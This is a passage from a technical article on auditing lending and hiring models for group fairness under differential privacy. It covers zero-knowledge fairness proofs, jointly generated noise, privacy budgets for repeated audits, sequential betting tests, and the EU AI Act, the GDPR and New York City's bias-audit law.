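Cryptographers call such a fingerprint a commitment. It reveals nothing about the data, and the operator can't later produce different data that match it. The lender can also commit to its model. This takes very little computation, but by itself it doesn't show that the model is fair or that the lender uses it. To show that, the lender needs a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else.

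*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) attaches a proof to each decision. The proof certifies that the committed model would make the same decision for anyone whose other details lie within a stated distance of the applicant's, whatever their race or sex. A model can do well on this measure, called individual fairness, and still approve far fewer people from B, for example because B's incomes are lower. If the model never receives the applicant's group, the certificate is even less informative about discrimination, because changing the group could not have changed the decision.

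Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, prove the parity gap itself, using the decisions that real applicants received:

1. The lender commits to its model and proves that the gap is below a set limit on test data.
2. Each applicant exchanges signed messages with the lender and sends the auditor a commitment to the application and the decision.
3. At the end of the quarter, the lender proves that the gap over all its recorded decisions is below the limit.
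4. The auditor picks random records from each group. For each one, the lender proves that the committed model made the decision and that the record matches the applicant's commitment.

Checking only some of the records makes the audit affordable. If the lender's cheating shifts the gap by d and the auditor checks ν records per group, then

chance of catching the lender ≥ 1 − (1 − d/2)^ν

With 3,800 checks per group, a lender that shifts the gap by one percentage point has about a five in a billion chance of escaping detection. In the loan example, the lender could reach a ratio of 0.80 by changing only 10 of group B's refusals to approvals. An auditor who checked 300 of B's 1,000 records would catch this 97% of the time.

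Two later systems test the model without involving applicants. *FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) proves an upper limit on unfairness calculated largely from the model's parameters, which avoids running the model on each record. The limit may be well above the true gap, so a fair model could fail. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) proves the parity gap on 32,768 real US mortgage applications, in 32 batches. The result was within 0.3 percentage points of the gap in the full test data.

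| System | Reported time | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| FairProof (Yadav and colleagues) | 1.2 minutes per decision, for a very small network | Gaps between groups |
| OATH (Franzese and colleagues) | 83 minutes per audit, for a simple model and 7,600 checks | Whether the applicants are real |
| FairZK (Zhang and Dong) | 6 minutes, for 47 million parameters | How the model treats its actual applicants |
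| ZK-SR117 (Uddin and colleagues) | Under 4 seconds per batch | Whether the bank deploys this model, and whether it could predict the sample |

OATH is slow for large models. Franzese and colleagues estimate that it takes 9.7 seconds per decision for a network with 42.5 million parameters, or about 112 days for the million decisions in their example. Uddin and colleagues point out that a trusted processor would be faster and simpler, although the auditor would then have to trust the chip's maker.

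A correct proof can also mislead if the operator knew the test data before committing to a model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable to this. In one experiment, a model scored over 99% accuracy on the audit data and under 30% on new data of the same kind. The remedy is to make the operator commit first and then test the model on data that had no part in its design. Decisions on real applicants meet this condition if the lender commits to its model at the start of the quarter.

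*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes an audit in which the operator runs its model on a large set of cases and the auditor retrieves some of the answers without revealing which ones. To pass reliably, the operator has to be fair across the whole set. The method alone doesn't prove that the answers came from the deployed model.

None of these proofs replaces privacy noise. OATH, for instance, reveals the exact size of each group, which can expose a new applicant's group, as shown earlier.

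### Proving that the noise is random

The auditor can't choose the noise, because an auditor who knew it could subtract it. The lender can't be trusted to choose it either, and the auditor can't tell from the results whether the noise is genuine. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves that an algorithm can pass every test based on its outputs and still have no differential privacy.

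Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, solve this by having both sides generate the noise. The noise in a count is the number of heads in a long series of coin flips, less the expected number:

1. For each coin, the lender secretly picks 0 or 1, commits to it, and proves that it is one of the two.
2. The lender and the auditor generate a public random bit for each coin. Each side commits to a random number before either reveals one, so neither can steer the result.
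3. Wherever the public bit is 1, the lender switches its secret bit.
4. The lender publishes the true count plus the sum of the final bits. Commitments to separate numbers can be combined into a commitment to their sum, so the auditor can check the total without seeing any of the bits.

Suppose the lender tries to inflate a count by picking 1 every time:

| | Coin 1 | Coin 2 | Coin 3 | Coin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
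| Lender's secret bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Public bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Final bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The final bits are random because the public bits are random, and they stay secret because the lender never reveals its picks. Here the four final bits add up to 2, the average number of heads in four fair coin flips.

The whole procedure took about 19 seconds of computing for one count over a million people with 262,144 coins, but the loss of accuracy matters more. Biswas and Cormode's guarantee requires 100 × ln(2/δ) ÷ ε² coins. If each count gets half the privacy budget, as in the loan table, an overall ε of 1 and a δ of one in a million require about 6,100 coins per count. Typical noise is then 39 people, compared with 2.8 for Laplace noise, and B's original ratio of 0.86 would be undecided instead of a pass. The formula is conservative, and an exact calculation would allow several times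 less noise.

The lender learns the final noise before it publishes anything, so it could abandon an unlucky run and blame a technical fault. The auditor would notice, but has to count the abandoned run as a failed audit, because otherwise the lender could rerun the audit until it passed, with a valid proof each time. Registering each audit under a single name, as in NoCherry, would help enforce this rule.

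### Whether the data are real

Biswas and Cormode have each person commit publicly to their own data, and OATH has each applicant send a commitment to the auditor. The operator then can't alter or drop those records unnoticed, but it can still add people who don't exist. After the higher cut-off, 16 invented applicants from B with applications strong enough for the model to approve would raise B's ratio from 0.78 to 0.80, and every proof would still be valid. Franzese and colleagues assume that nobody creates fake applicants and that real ones describe themselves truthfully.

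A lender could also handle some applications outside the system, leaving no commitments for them. If applicants could look themselves up in a public list of commitments and 5% did, there would be a 76% chance that at least one of 28 omitted applicants noticed.

Official signatures can authenticate some of the data. *Towards Verifiable Differentially-Private Polling* (2022) describes how people could prove their age from a digitally signed identity card while the published total stays differentially private. This wouldn't help with characteristics the card doesn't record, which usually include race. If the lender estimates race with BISG, a proof can show that it applied the formula correctly, but the estimates may still be wrong.

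I think the most useful check is to contact a random sample of the listed applicants. A sample of 100 of B's applicants would include at least one of the 16 invented people 81% of the time. But the auditor would have to hold some applicants' names, which much of this cryptography is designed to avoid.

### Audits that need less cooperation

An outside auditor can instead send test cases to the model and compare its answers across groups, but it is hard to know what real applicants look like. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) trained a model on data from Californians to predict who earns over $50,000, and its parity gap by sex was 0.01. When they tested it on people from other states, the estimated gap was wrong by 0.13 on average, and data from six of those states would have led to a false verdict.

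In one proposal, the operator releases a single private dataset. The auditor first states how many records it needs and which group it wants to protect. The operator runs its model on its own data, then either applies randomised response to every column or generates synthetic records with similar statistics. The auditor can calculate any fairness measure from the released data without querying the model.

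On two sets of US census data at ε = 10, the synthetic records gave much smaller errors than test queries for all three fairness measures. Randomised response did about as well as the queries or better. But the queries were a weak comparison, because they combined random values of each attribute, which described many implausible people. An ε of 10 also lets an attacker's odds grow 22,000-fold, and accuracy fell when ε was smaller. Privacy protection may be even weaker for randomised response, because the published formula gives each column the full ε. A record with 14 columns, as in the Adult data, would then have a total ε of up to 140.

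The auditor also can't tell from the released data whether the operator was honest. The operator could have labeled the data with a fairer model than the deployed one, or made them up. Releasing the data once limits the privacy loss only if the operator generated just one version, and the auditor can't tell how many it discarded.

Several auditors can pool the answers they get from a model. If one sends 500 queries to study sex and another sends 500 to study race, pooling gives each of them 1,000 answers and cuts sampling error by about 29%. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues, 2024) found that sharing answers generally improves accuracy, but that planning all the queries together can reduce accuracy as more auditors join. This is probably because the plan divides people by every combination of characteristics. Five yes-or-no characteristics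 already make 32 combinations, and sending an equal number of queries for each would use many of them on rare combinations. The analysis assumes that the characteristics are unrelated, which is often false.

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) removes the need for a trusted party to combine the answers. Each auditor keeps its queries private and exchanges only summaries, which it can protect with differential privacy. The method assumes that the honest auditors' queries together represent the people the model serves, and that the operator can't distinguish those queries from ordinary use. The second assumption is plausible for a search engine, but a lender that verifies identities would probably notice invented applicants.

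## Repeating the audit while the model is in use

Repeating an audit can use up more of people's privacy budget, and each repeat is another chance for a false alarm.

### Spending the privacy budget over time

If every audit covers different people, each audit can use the full privacy budget. An applicant who appears only in the second quarter's table has a guarantee of ε = 1 no matter how many other tables the lender publishes, because those tables contain nothing about that person.

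When repeated audits include the same people, they have to share one privacy budget. Suppose the lender also reviews the credit limits of 9,060 existing customers every month, with the same numbers as in the loan table, and wants to keep each customer's total privacy loss for the year at ε = 1. If the losses are simply added, each of the 12 audits gets ε = 1/12. The typical noise per count rises from 2.8 people to 34. The group size at which privacy noise equals sampling error, about 17/ε², rises from 17 to about 2,400. Group B has only 1,000 members, and the 95% interval for its impact ratio widens from 0.80–0.93 to 0.75–0.98.

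Simple addition assumes that every audit produces the most revealing result possible, which is very unlikely to happen 12 times. Rényi differential privacy, a variant that measures a kind of average leak instead of the worst one, gives a tighter total. Csillag and Mesquita (2025), in *Differentially Private E-Values*, set out the rules for adding up the leaks and converting the sum back to an ordinary ε. With Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each count, K audits of the loan table have a total of

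ε = K × α ÷ σ² + ln(1/δ) ÷ (α − 1)

where α is any number above 1, and the auditor picks the one that makes ε smallest. An exact calculation for Gaussian noise does better still. This table gives the group size at which privacy noise equals sampling error, for a yearly total of ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million:

| Audits per year | Simple addition, Laplace noise | Rényi formula, Gaussian noise | Exact calculation, Gaussian noise |
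|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 120 | 74 |
| 4 | 270 | 480 | 300 |
| 12 | 2,400 | 1,400 | 890 |
| 52 | 45,000 | 6,200 | 3,900 |

The required size grows with the square of the number of audits if their privacy losses are simply added, but only linearly with Gaussian noise. Tighter accounting is therefore worthwhile for monthly audits but not for quarterly ones.

Auditing a different random twelfth of the customers each month, at the full ε = 1, would not avoid the problem. Each group would be a twelfth as large, so the noise would be just as large relative to the group, and sampling error would grow. Resetting the budget every January wouldn't avoid it either, because a customer of ten years would have a total ε of 10.

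### Running totals

The lender may want to publish totals for the year to date. If it recounted everyone each month, January's applicants would appear in 12 tables. The binary tree mechanism instead adds noise to the counts for single months, pairs of months, blocks of four and blocks of eight. The total for seven months is the sum of three noisy counts: months 1–4, months 5–6 and month 7. Over a year, each applicant is in at most four blocks, so each block can use a quarter of the budget.

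A simpler method is to publish each month's table once, at the full ε, and add the tables up. These are the typical errors in a running count at a total ε of 1, at the point in the series where each method is least accurate:

| Number of periods | Recounting everyone | Adding up the periods | Binary tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (months) | 34 | 10 | 20 |
| 365 (days) | 1,000 | 54 | 72 |
| 8,760 (hours) | 25,000 | 260 | 140 |

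The tree beats recounting, but it beats simple adding only over far more periods than most audits have. For very long series it is essentially the best method possible. *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, 2026) and *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Harrison and Leeman, 2026) prove that with n periods, the largest error of any ε-differentially private method must grow at least as fast as (log n)², the rate at which the tree's error grows. Both results assume that each person contributes to only one period, so the tree does not help with customers who return every month.

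### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a fair model if the auditor runs it once, on an amount of data fixed in advance. If the auditor runs it on new data every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If the auditor instead retests all the data collected so far each month, the chance is lower, about 20%, because the tests share data, but it keeps rising as long as the testing continues.

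An auditor who knows the testing schedule in advance can correct for repeated testing. With four equally spaced tests on accumulating data, using a significance level of about 1.8% for each test keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that planned schedules can detect an effect more readily than methods that allow a test at any time. But a planned schedule doesn't cover an extra test after a complaint, or monitoring with no end date.

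### Testing by betting

The method of Chugg and colleagues allows the auditor to look at any time. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets that the model is unfair. For each pair of applicants, one from A and one from B, with approvals counted as 1 and refusals as 0,

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (A's decision − B's decision)]

The auditor chooses λ before seeing the pair, using the results so far. With λ = 0.2, wealth grows by 20% if the lender approves the applicant from A and refuses the one from B, falls by 20% if it does the reverse, and otherwise stays the same.

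If the two groups have equal selection rates, gains and losses cancel on average for any λ, so no betting strategy has a positive expected profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, where α is the false-alarm rate, not the α in the Rényi formula. An auditor who wants a 5% false-alarm rate stops and declares the model unfair when wealth reaches 20.

Chugg and colleagues also prove that the test eventually detects any constant gap, and that the expected number of pairs it needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the gap. For the lender's gap of 0.07, the best fixed bet is 0.14, which would bring wealth to 20 after about 610 pairs, or eight weeks of applicants from B. A real auditor would need longer because they wouldn't know the best bet at the start.

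B's gap of 0.07 is within the four-fifths threshold, so this test would raise an alarm about a permitted difference. To allow a tolerance, the auditor can play two games, one betting that A's advantage exceeds the tolerance and the other that B's does, and stop when the wealth in either game reaches 2/α.

Chugg and colleagues tested the betting method on models of credit default, income and health insurance that violated equal opportunity. They compared it with a permutation test, which checks how often randomly reassigned groups would show as large a gap. Repeating the permutation test on successive batches without correction gave false-alarm rates above 50% in some settings. Halving the significance level with each batch controlled the rate on stable data but delayed detection. The betting method kept to the intended rate and nearly always detected violations fastest at any given false-alarm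 rate. These results are good evidence against repeating a test without correction, but Chugg and colleagues did not compare betting with other sequential tests.

A betting test of this kind can give evidence that a model violates the fairness requirement, but not that it complies. To show compliance, the auditor needs to run a second test, betting that the model complies. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) constructs tests for both claims.

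### Auditors who see only the model's outputs

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, studied an outside auditor who can query a model at most 4,000 times. After each query, the auditor compares how well the data fit a gap above the tolerance with how well they fit one below it. The auditor stops when one explanation is sufficiently better, and otherwise reports the audit as inconclusive. The models predicted who earns over $50,000, the groups were men and women, and the tolerance was 5 percentage points. Average numbers of queries over 20 runs were:

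| Data and measure | True gap | Decisions only | Probability scores | Raw scores (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California census, parity | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Adult, parity | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 2,757 | 2,512 |

Access to scores as well as decisions helped with parity, but the auditor was then measuring gaps in average scores, which are not the same as gaps in decisions. The scores did not help in the last row, where the gap was close to the tolerance and 80% of audits using decisions alone were inconclusive.

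Pitsiorlas and colleagues compare this with an audit that always uses the full sample. That audit was right every time in the last row because its sample was the entire pool of 3,362 people from which they had calculated the true gap. They don't claim an exact error guarantee for their stopping rule, so it is less suitable than betting where a verdict has legal consequences.

### Private versions of the betting test

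Publishing the wealth after every pair would reveal individual results. If it rises by 14%, the lender approved the applicant from A and refused the one from B, and a lender that knows its own decisions could tell which was which. Csillag and Mesquita therefore add noise to the wealth. Their method works for any e-value, which is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the model complies. Wealth is one example. They multiply it by random noise:

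private e-value = e-value × e^(−ξ)

If the noise ξ were symmetric around zero, it would raise the average above 1, because multiplying by e adds more than dividing by e removes. The paper therefore shifts the noise just far enough to keep the average at or below 1. It proves that the result is private and still a valid e-value, and that the auditor can multiply results from batches of different people without weakening the guarantee.

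Each release lowers the logarithm of the e-value by a fixed amount on average, however many people the batch contains. If one person can change that logarithm by at most 0.2, the reduction is about 0.57 per release at ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million. An alarm requires the logarithm to reach ln 20, or 3.0. Monthly releases would lower it by 6.9 over a year and quarterly ones by 2.3, so releasing results more often can delay detection. If the auditor pairs applicants by group, moving one person from B to A could change every later pair. The auditor can avoid this by comparing the groups within fixed blocks of applicants.

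In the monitoring experiment, the private test often raised an alarm almost as soon as the non-private one. The experiment tracked a model's overall error, rather than a gap between groups, on a forestry dataset with a simulated change. Its ε values are for Rényi differential privacy. With the noise used, a Rényi ε of 0.1 at α = 2 corresponds to an ordinary ε of about 1.7.

Jacobsen, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Differentially Private Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, work out how much evidence any private test can gain per person. Let P be the distribution of the data if the model complies and Q the distribution if it doesn't. In the long run, the most that the logarithm of an ε-differentially private e-value can grow per person is

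the smallest value, over all distributions Q′, of KL(Q′ ‖ P) + ε × TV(Q′, Q)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is the evidence against P that an ordinary test would gain per person if the data came from Q′. The total variation distance (TV) is the share of records that would have to change to turn Q′ into Q. Without privacy, the limit would be KL(Q ‖ P). A test reaches the private limit by capping how much any one record can count for or against the model.

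Suppose the lender approves half of A, and the auditor wants to distinguish an approval rate of 40% for B, exactly four-fifths, from one of 35%. An approval in B is 0.875 times as likely under the second rate, and a refusal is 1.083 times as likely. Their ratio is 1.24, so once e^ε exceeds 1.24 no record needs capping. Privacy then costs nothing in the long run:

| ε | Data needed, relative to no privacy | Fewest applicants from B, on average |
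|---|---|---|
| 0.21 or more | 1.0 times | 360 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 times | 500 |
| 0.01 | 11 times | 3,900 |

The last column follows from a lower bound that Jacobsen and colleagues prove for every private sequential test, calculated here for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. Their algorithm collects data in growing batches and adds noise once per batch. It can come within any chosen factor of the best rate, but a factor closer to 1 means a longer wait for the first result. In simulations with that factor set at 3, it consistently stopped earlier than DP-SPRT, a recent private test designed for such data.

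The theory compares two fully specified distributions, but a real auditor doesn't know either group's selection rate. Jacobsen and colleagues leave the case of unknown rates to future work.

They also point out that the auditor can turn the output of any private method into an e-value without weakening privacy. A lender that already publishes a noisy table each quarter could use this:

e-value for one quarter = e^(−θ × Z − θ²/2), where Z = (ln of noisy ratio − ln 0.80) ÷ s

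Here s is the typical error in the log ratio, including privacy noise, and θ is a positive number that the auditor fixes in advance. If the true ratio is 0.80, this averages about 1, and if the ratio is higher, it averages less. The auditor multiplies the quarters together and raises an alarm at 20. The method relies on the normal approximation, so it suits B but not C. With the best choice of θ, and A's selection rate at 45% as after the higher cut-off, the average number of quarters of evidence needed is:

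| B's true impact ratio | No noise | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 15 | 15 | 42 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

At ε = 1, the noise added for privacy has little effect here on how long it takes to detect a violation. That time depends mostly on how far the model is from the fairness threshold, and a small violation can go undetected for years even without noise.

### Choosing the interval

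Shorter intervals reveal a large change sooner but divide the applicants into smaller tables, each with its own noise. If the applicants are different people every time and each table uses ε = 1, the lender would need this much extra data to reach an alarm about B:

| Interval | Applicants from B per table | Extra data because of privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 1,000 | 2% |
| Month | 333 | 5% |
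| Week | 77 | 23% |
| Day | 11 | 160% |

Monthly tables seem a good compromise for new applicants. Quarterly tables are better for existing customers, because every audit uses some of their privacy budget. The lender should also run an audit whenever it introduces a new model or cut-off, since waiting for the next scheduled date would leave the riskiest period unmeasured.

### Waiting for outcomes and labels

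The outcomes needed to measure equal opportunity may not be known for years. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) replayed COMPAS scores from Florida in date order. A prediction that someone would reoffend counts as a false positive only after the person has gone two years without reoffending, so the monitor could not assess false positives for the first two years. It then detected unfairness in less than a month, but the unfair tool had been scoring people throughout the wait.

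Some outcomes never arrive, such as repayment by applicants the lender refused. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats a missing outcome as one with infinite delay, but separates the delay from the operator's selection of which outcomes to observe, because only the selection causes bias. The lender could approve a small random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse and give their outcomes more weight. This costs money and may leave some people with debts they can't repay.

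Group labels can also arrive late. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) found delays in recording race for nearly three in four patients in a US health dataset. The delays varied by race and distorted the measured disparities.

Late data also affect the privacy budget. If the lender reissued the first quarter's table whenever new labels came in, each reissue would use more of the budget for everyone already in it. The lender can instead publish a separate table of the late arrivals and add it to the first, so that each person still appears only once. A table of repayments two years later has to share a budget with the table of decisions, because it covers people who were already in that table.

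### Telling a changed model from a changed population

The most direct way to tell whether the model update or a change in applicants lowered group B's impact ratio is to run the old model on the new applicants. If the ratio is 0.78 with the new model and 0.86 with the old one on the same people, the update caused the fall. If both models give 0.78, the applicants have changed.

Publishing the exact gaps of both the old and new models for the same people would allow the two-model attack described earlier. The auditor can prevent this by making one noisy table that counts how many people in each group are approved by both models, only the old one, only the new one, or neither. Like any finer split of the table, this needs no extra noise per count.

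Ceross and Zhu (2026) show in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* how the upward bias of absolute gaps, described earlier, can distort such comparisons. In one of their examples, the old model treats both groups equally and the update creates a gap of 5 percentage points. Sampling error adds about 2 points to the old model's measured gap and almost nothing to the new one's, so on average the audit reports an increase of only 3 points. Averaging over ten periods reduces the variance of this estimate but not its bias.

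They also found that how an auditor constructs the interval matters. In 2,000 simulated audits, switching from one standard method to another raised the number of correct verdicts from 78 to 376, but wrong verdicts rose from 3 to 43. In 13 of those 43, the auditor would have concluded that the update had reduced a gap it had actually widened. An auditor should therefore not prefer a method just because it produces more verdicts.

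Even if the old model is no longer available, the auditor may be able to measure the change in the population. Asiaee and Aryan show that current scores are enough to estimate what share of each group would repay, provided the model's error rates within each group have not changed. In the earlier example of a local downturn, the auditor could use B's lower selection rate to estimate how far that share fell. But a fall in the true positive rate could produce the same selection rate, so the auditor has to assume part of what they want to find out.

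*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors a default-risk model by taking each month's number of defaults as given and testing only how well the scores predict which loans default. A recession that raises defaults evenly across borrowers therefore does not trigger an alert.

### What an alarm should trigger

A test that multiplies evidence from the first day can be very slow to detect a later change. With θ = 1, two years at a ratio of 0.86 would shrink the product so much that a sudden fall to 0.70 would take about ten quarters to raise an alarm, instead of two. CUSUM, a standard method from industrial quality control, solves this by resetting the evidence to its starting value whenever the evidence drops below that value. In exchange, the auditor gives up the lifetime limit of 5% on false alarms. With the alarm threshold still at 20, a compliant model would average at least 20 quarters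 between false alarms.

CUSUM needs no further privacy protection if the auditor calculates it from published noisy tables, but if the auditor uses exact records, the date of the alarm can reveal information about them. *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy* (Xie and Zhang, 2025) adds Laplace noise to both the CUSUM statistic and the alarm threshold. It proves limits on false alarms and delay, and finds that weak privacy protection causes almost no extra delay when false alarms have to be very rare. *Sequential Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams with Differential Privacy* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) extends the method to several data streams, only some of which change. An auditor could use it to monitor several regions at once.

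An alarm can come from a model that never met the fairness limit, rather than from drift. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) ran CUSUM on 21 combinations of model and dataset after an attempt to make the models fairer. CUSUM flagged nine almost immediately because they had never met the limit of 0.1, and five during a simulated shift. It never flagged the other seven, including one whose gap rose from 0.01 to about 0.13 but didn't stay above the limit long enough to trigger an alarm.

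The operator should decide what will follow an alarm before monitoring starts:

1. Check for missing records and changes in how people get their group labels.
2. Compare the old and new models on the same recent applicants.
3. If the update caused the disparity, return to the previous model or cut-off while investigating.
4. If the population changed, test any proposed correction on new data before using it, since updating the hospital models did not reliably narrow their gaps.
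5. Review the applications that the lender refused after the change began.
6. Restart the test, and record the alarm even if the explanation turns out to be harmless.

The investigation will need more detail than the routine audit, and further tables about the same applicants would use more of their privacy budget. The auditor can prepare by splitting the routine table by region or product from the start, or by holding back part of each period's budget.

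## What regulators ask for and whether a private audit can supply it

None of the laws below sets an acceptable ε, and only New York City's requires an operator to publish selection rates by group. The others either let the operator choose the measure or make disparities relevant only once someone alleges discrimination.

| Regime | What must be measured | By whom | How often | Would noisy figures do? |
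|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Possible bias in training and test data, and continued compliance in use | The system's provider | Throughout its life, at no fixed interval | Probably, if the noise is small beside sampling error |
| New York City, hiring tools | Selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and both combined | An independent auditor | Every year | Doubtful, because the rules define exact figures |
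| Colorado, from 2027 | No fairness figure | Nobody | Never | Only as evidence in a discrimination case |
| California, from 2027 | Privacy risks, but no set fairness figure | The business | When the risks change, and at least every three years | Probably, as supporting evidence |
| US federal employment law | Disparities, if someone brings a case | The plaintiff or an agency | Case by case | Rarely, because a court can order the exact records |

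### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, postponing these duties to 2 December 2027 and widening the permission to use sensitive data to look for bias. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

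From December 2027, the organisation that develops the system, called the provider, will have to examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could harm fundamental rights (*Article 10*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). This duty covers data sets, not live decisions. A separate article covers monitoring after release (*Article 72*, consolidated text, European Commission's AI Act Service Desk). It requires the provider to collect data on the system's performance throughout its life and use them to evaluate whether the system still meets the high-risk requirements.

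Article 72 does not specify a fairness measure, threshold or interval. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, which may specify some of these. Until then, a quarterly noisy table like the invented lender's seems a reasonable way to comply. At ε = 1, the noise hardly affects group B's ratio, so a supervisor would learn almost nothing more from the exact counts.

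Many models already in use will be exempt from these duties, because the high-risk rules apply to a system released before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Suppose the lender's model is in use by November 2027 and a local downturn then cuts B's impact ratio to 0.76, as in the earlier example. The design has not changed, so the Act does not require the lender to detect this drift.

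### Using sensitive data to look for bias

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of data, such as ethnicity, religion and health, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so an audit that compares groups by sex needs only an ordinary legal basis. Estimating ethnicity from names probably doesn't avoid the prohibition, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that it also covers data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly.

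Article 4a of the amended AI Act provides an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The operator has to meet six conditions, and the right-hand column gives their likely consequences for an audit:

| Condition in Article 4a | Consequence for the audit |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | The operator has to explain why it needs real labels |
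| Limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art privacy measures | Differential privacy is a natural candidate, but the text names only pseudonymisation |
| Strict, documented control of access | Few people can see the exact table |
| No other party receives or accesses the data | An outside auditor can't hold the labels |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever is first | The operator can't keep labels indefinitely to compare one year with another |
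| Written reasons why the processing was strictly necessary | The operator has to record its reasoning |

Differential privacy helps most with the fourth and fifth conditions. If the noisy table is anonymous, the operator can give it to an outside auditor and keep it after deleting the labels. The auditor can then track the impact ratio for years without anyone storing a register of people's ethnicity.

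The fourth condition causes problems for some of the designs described earlier. LinkedIn's two teams are arguably one party because they belong to the same company. In the InfoJobs design, an independent organisation sends the platform a secret share of each applicant's ethnicity, and Article 4a doesn't specify whether that counts as transmitting the data.

Lewis Silkin reports that the Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be necessary, but lawmakers restored the word "strictly". The stricter wording could limit how many people an operator may ask for labels. As calculated earlier, about 1,860 applicants from B give a model with a true ratio of 0.86 an 80% chance of passing at ε = 1, so a lender with 100,000 such applicants would find it hard to justify collecting labels for all of them. A random sample would also be easier to protect, although sampling error would be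 larger.

Article 4a's first paragraph allows providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when examining data sets as Article 10 requires. Its second paragraph covers organisations that use high-risk systems, which the Act calls deployers, and both providers and deployers of all other systems. A lender that built its own model can therefore rely on the second paragraph to audit its live decisions. A software company that only sold the lender the model has to rely on the first paragraph, and because that paragraph is tied to Article 10, it is less clear that the company can do the same. The second paragraph also states that it creates no obligation to look for bias.

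A supervisor may not have to accept the noisy figures as final. The amended Act lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enter business premises, copy records and order an operator to retain data. The office supervises AI built into very large online platforms, which include Facebook and LinkedIn, while national financial supervisors still oversee banks' credit models. National equality bodies can also obtain documents through the responsible supervisor. An operator that deletes its labels as Article 4a requires may have only the noisy table left to show them, so it has another reason to prove at the time of the audit that the table is genuine.

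### Whether noisy results are anonymous under the GDPR

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. Under its recital 26, information is personal if someone could identify the person it concerns by means they are reasonably likely to use, but neither the regulation nor the Court of Justice has specified what value of ε makes a table anonymous.

The EU's data-protection authorities considered differential privacy in a 2014 joint opinion and proposed three tests: whether anyone can single out a person, link two records about the same person, or infer something about a person with significant probability. They also concluded that noisy results remain personal data for an organisation that keeps the original records, because it can still identify the people in them. On that view, the lender's table is personal data for the lender at any value of ε.

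The Court of Justice took a more flexible approach in September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, an EU banking authority. It held that data with names replaced by codes are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The case did not concern noisy statistics, but the same reasoning suggests judging a published table by whether its readers have reasonable means of identifying anyone from it.

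The third test, inference, is the one that ε addresses directly. About 11% of the lender's applicants belong to B. A reader who knows only this could, at worst, become this sure that a particular applicant is in B:

| Total ε of everything published | Highest possible certainty |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 4.5 | 92% |

An operator can therefore make a good case that a table at ε = 1 is anonymous for outside readers. At ε = 4.5, the guarantee alone isn't enough to make that case, and the operator would also need other protections. These figures apply to the total ε over all releases, so a table that was anonymous when published could stop being anonymous after the operator releases many more tables about the same people.

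In the local model, by contrast, a randomised label attached to a named applicant is still personal data, even if the label is false, because the GDPR also covers inaccurate data. Shuffling the labels and removing the names strengthens the case that the data are anonymous.

In the central model, producing the table requires a legal basis such as Article 4a even if the output is anonymous, because someone has to process each person's true ethnicity.

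### New York City's annual bias audits

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. An audit by the company's own staff, like LinkedIn's, would not qualify.

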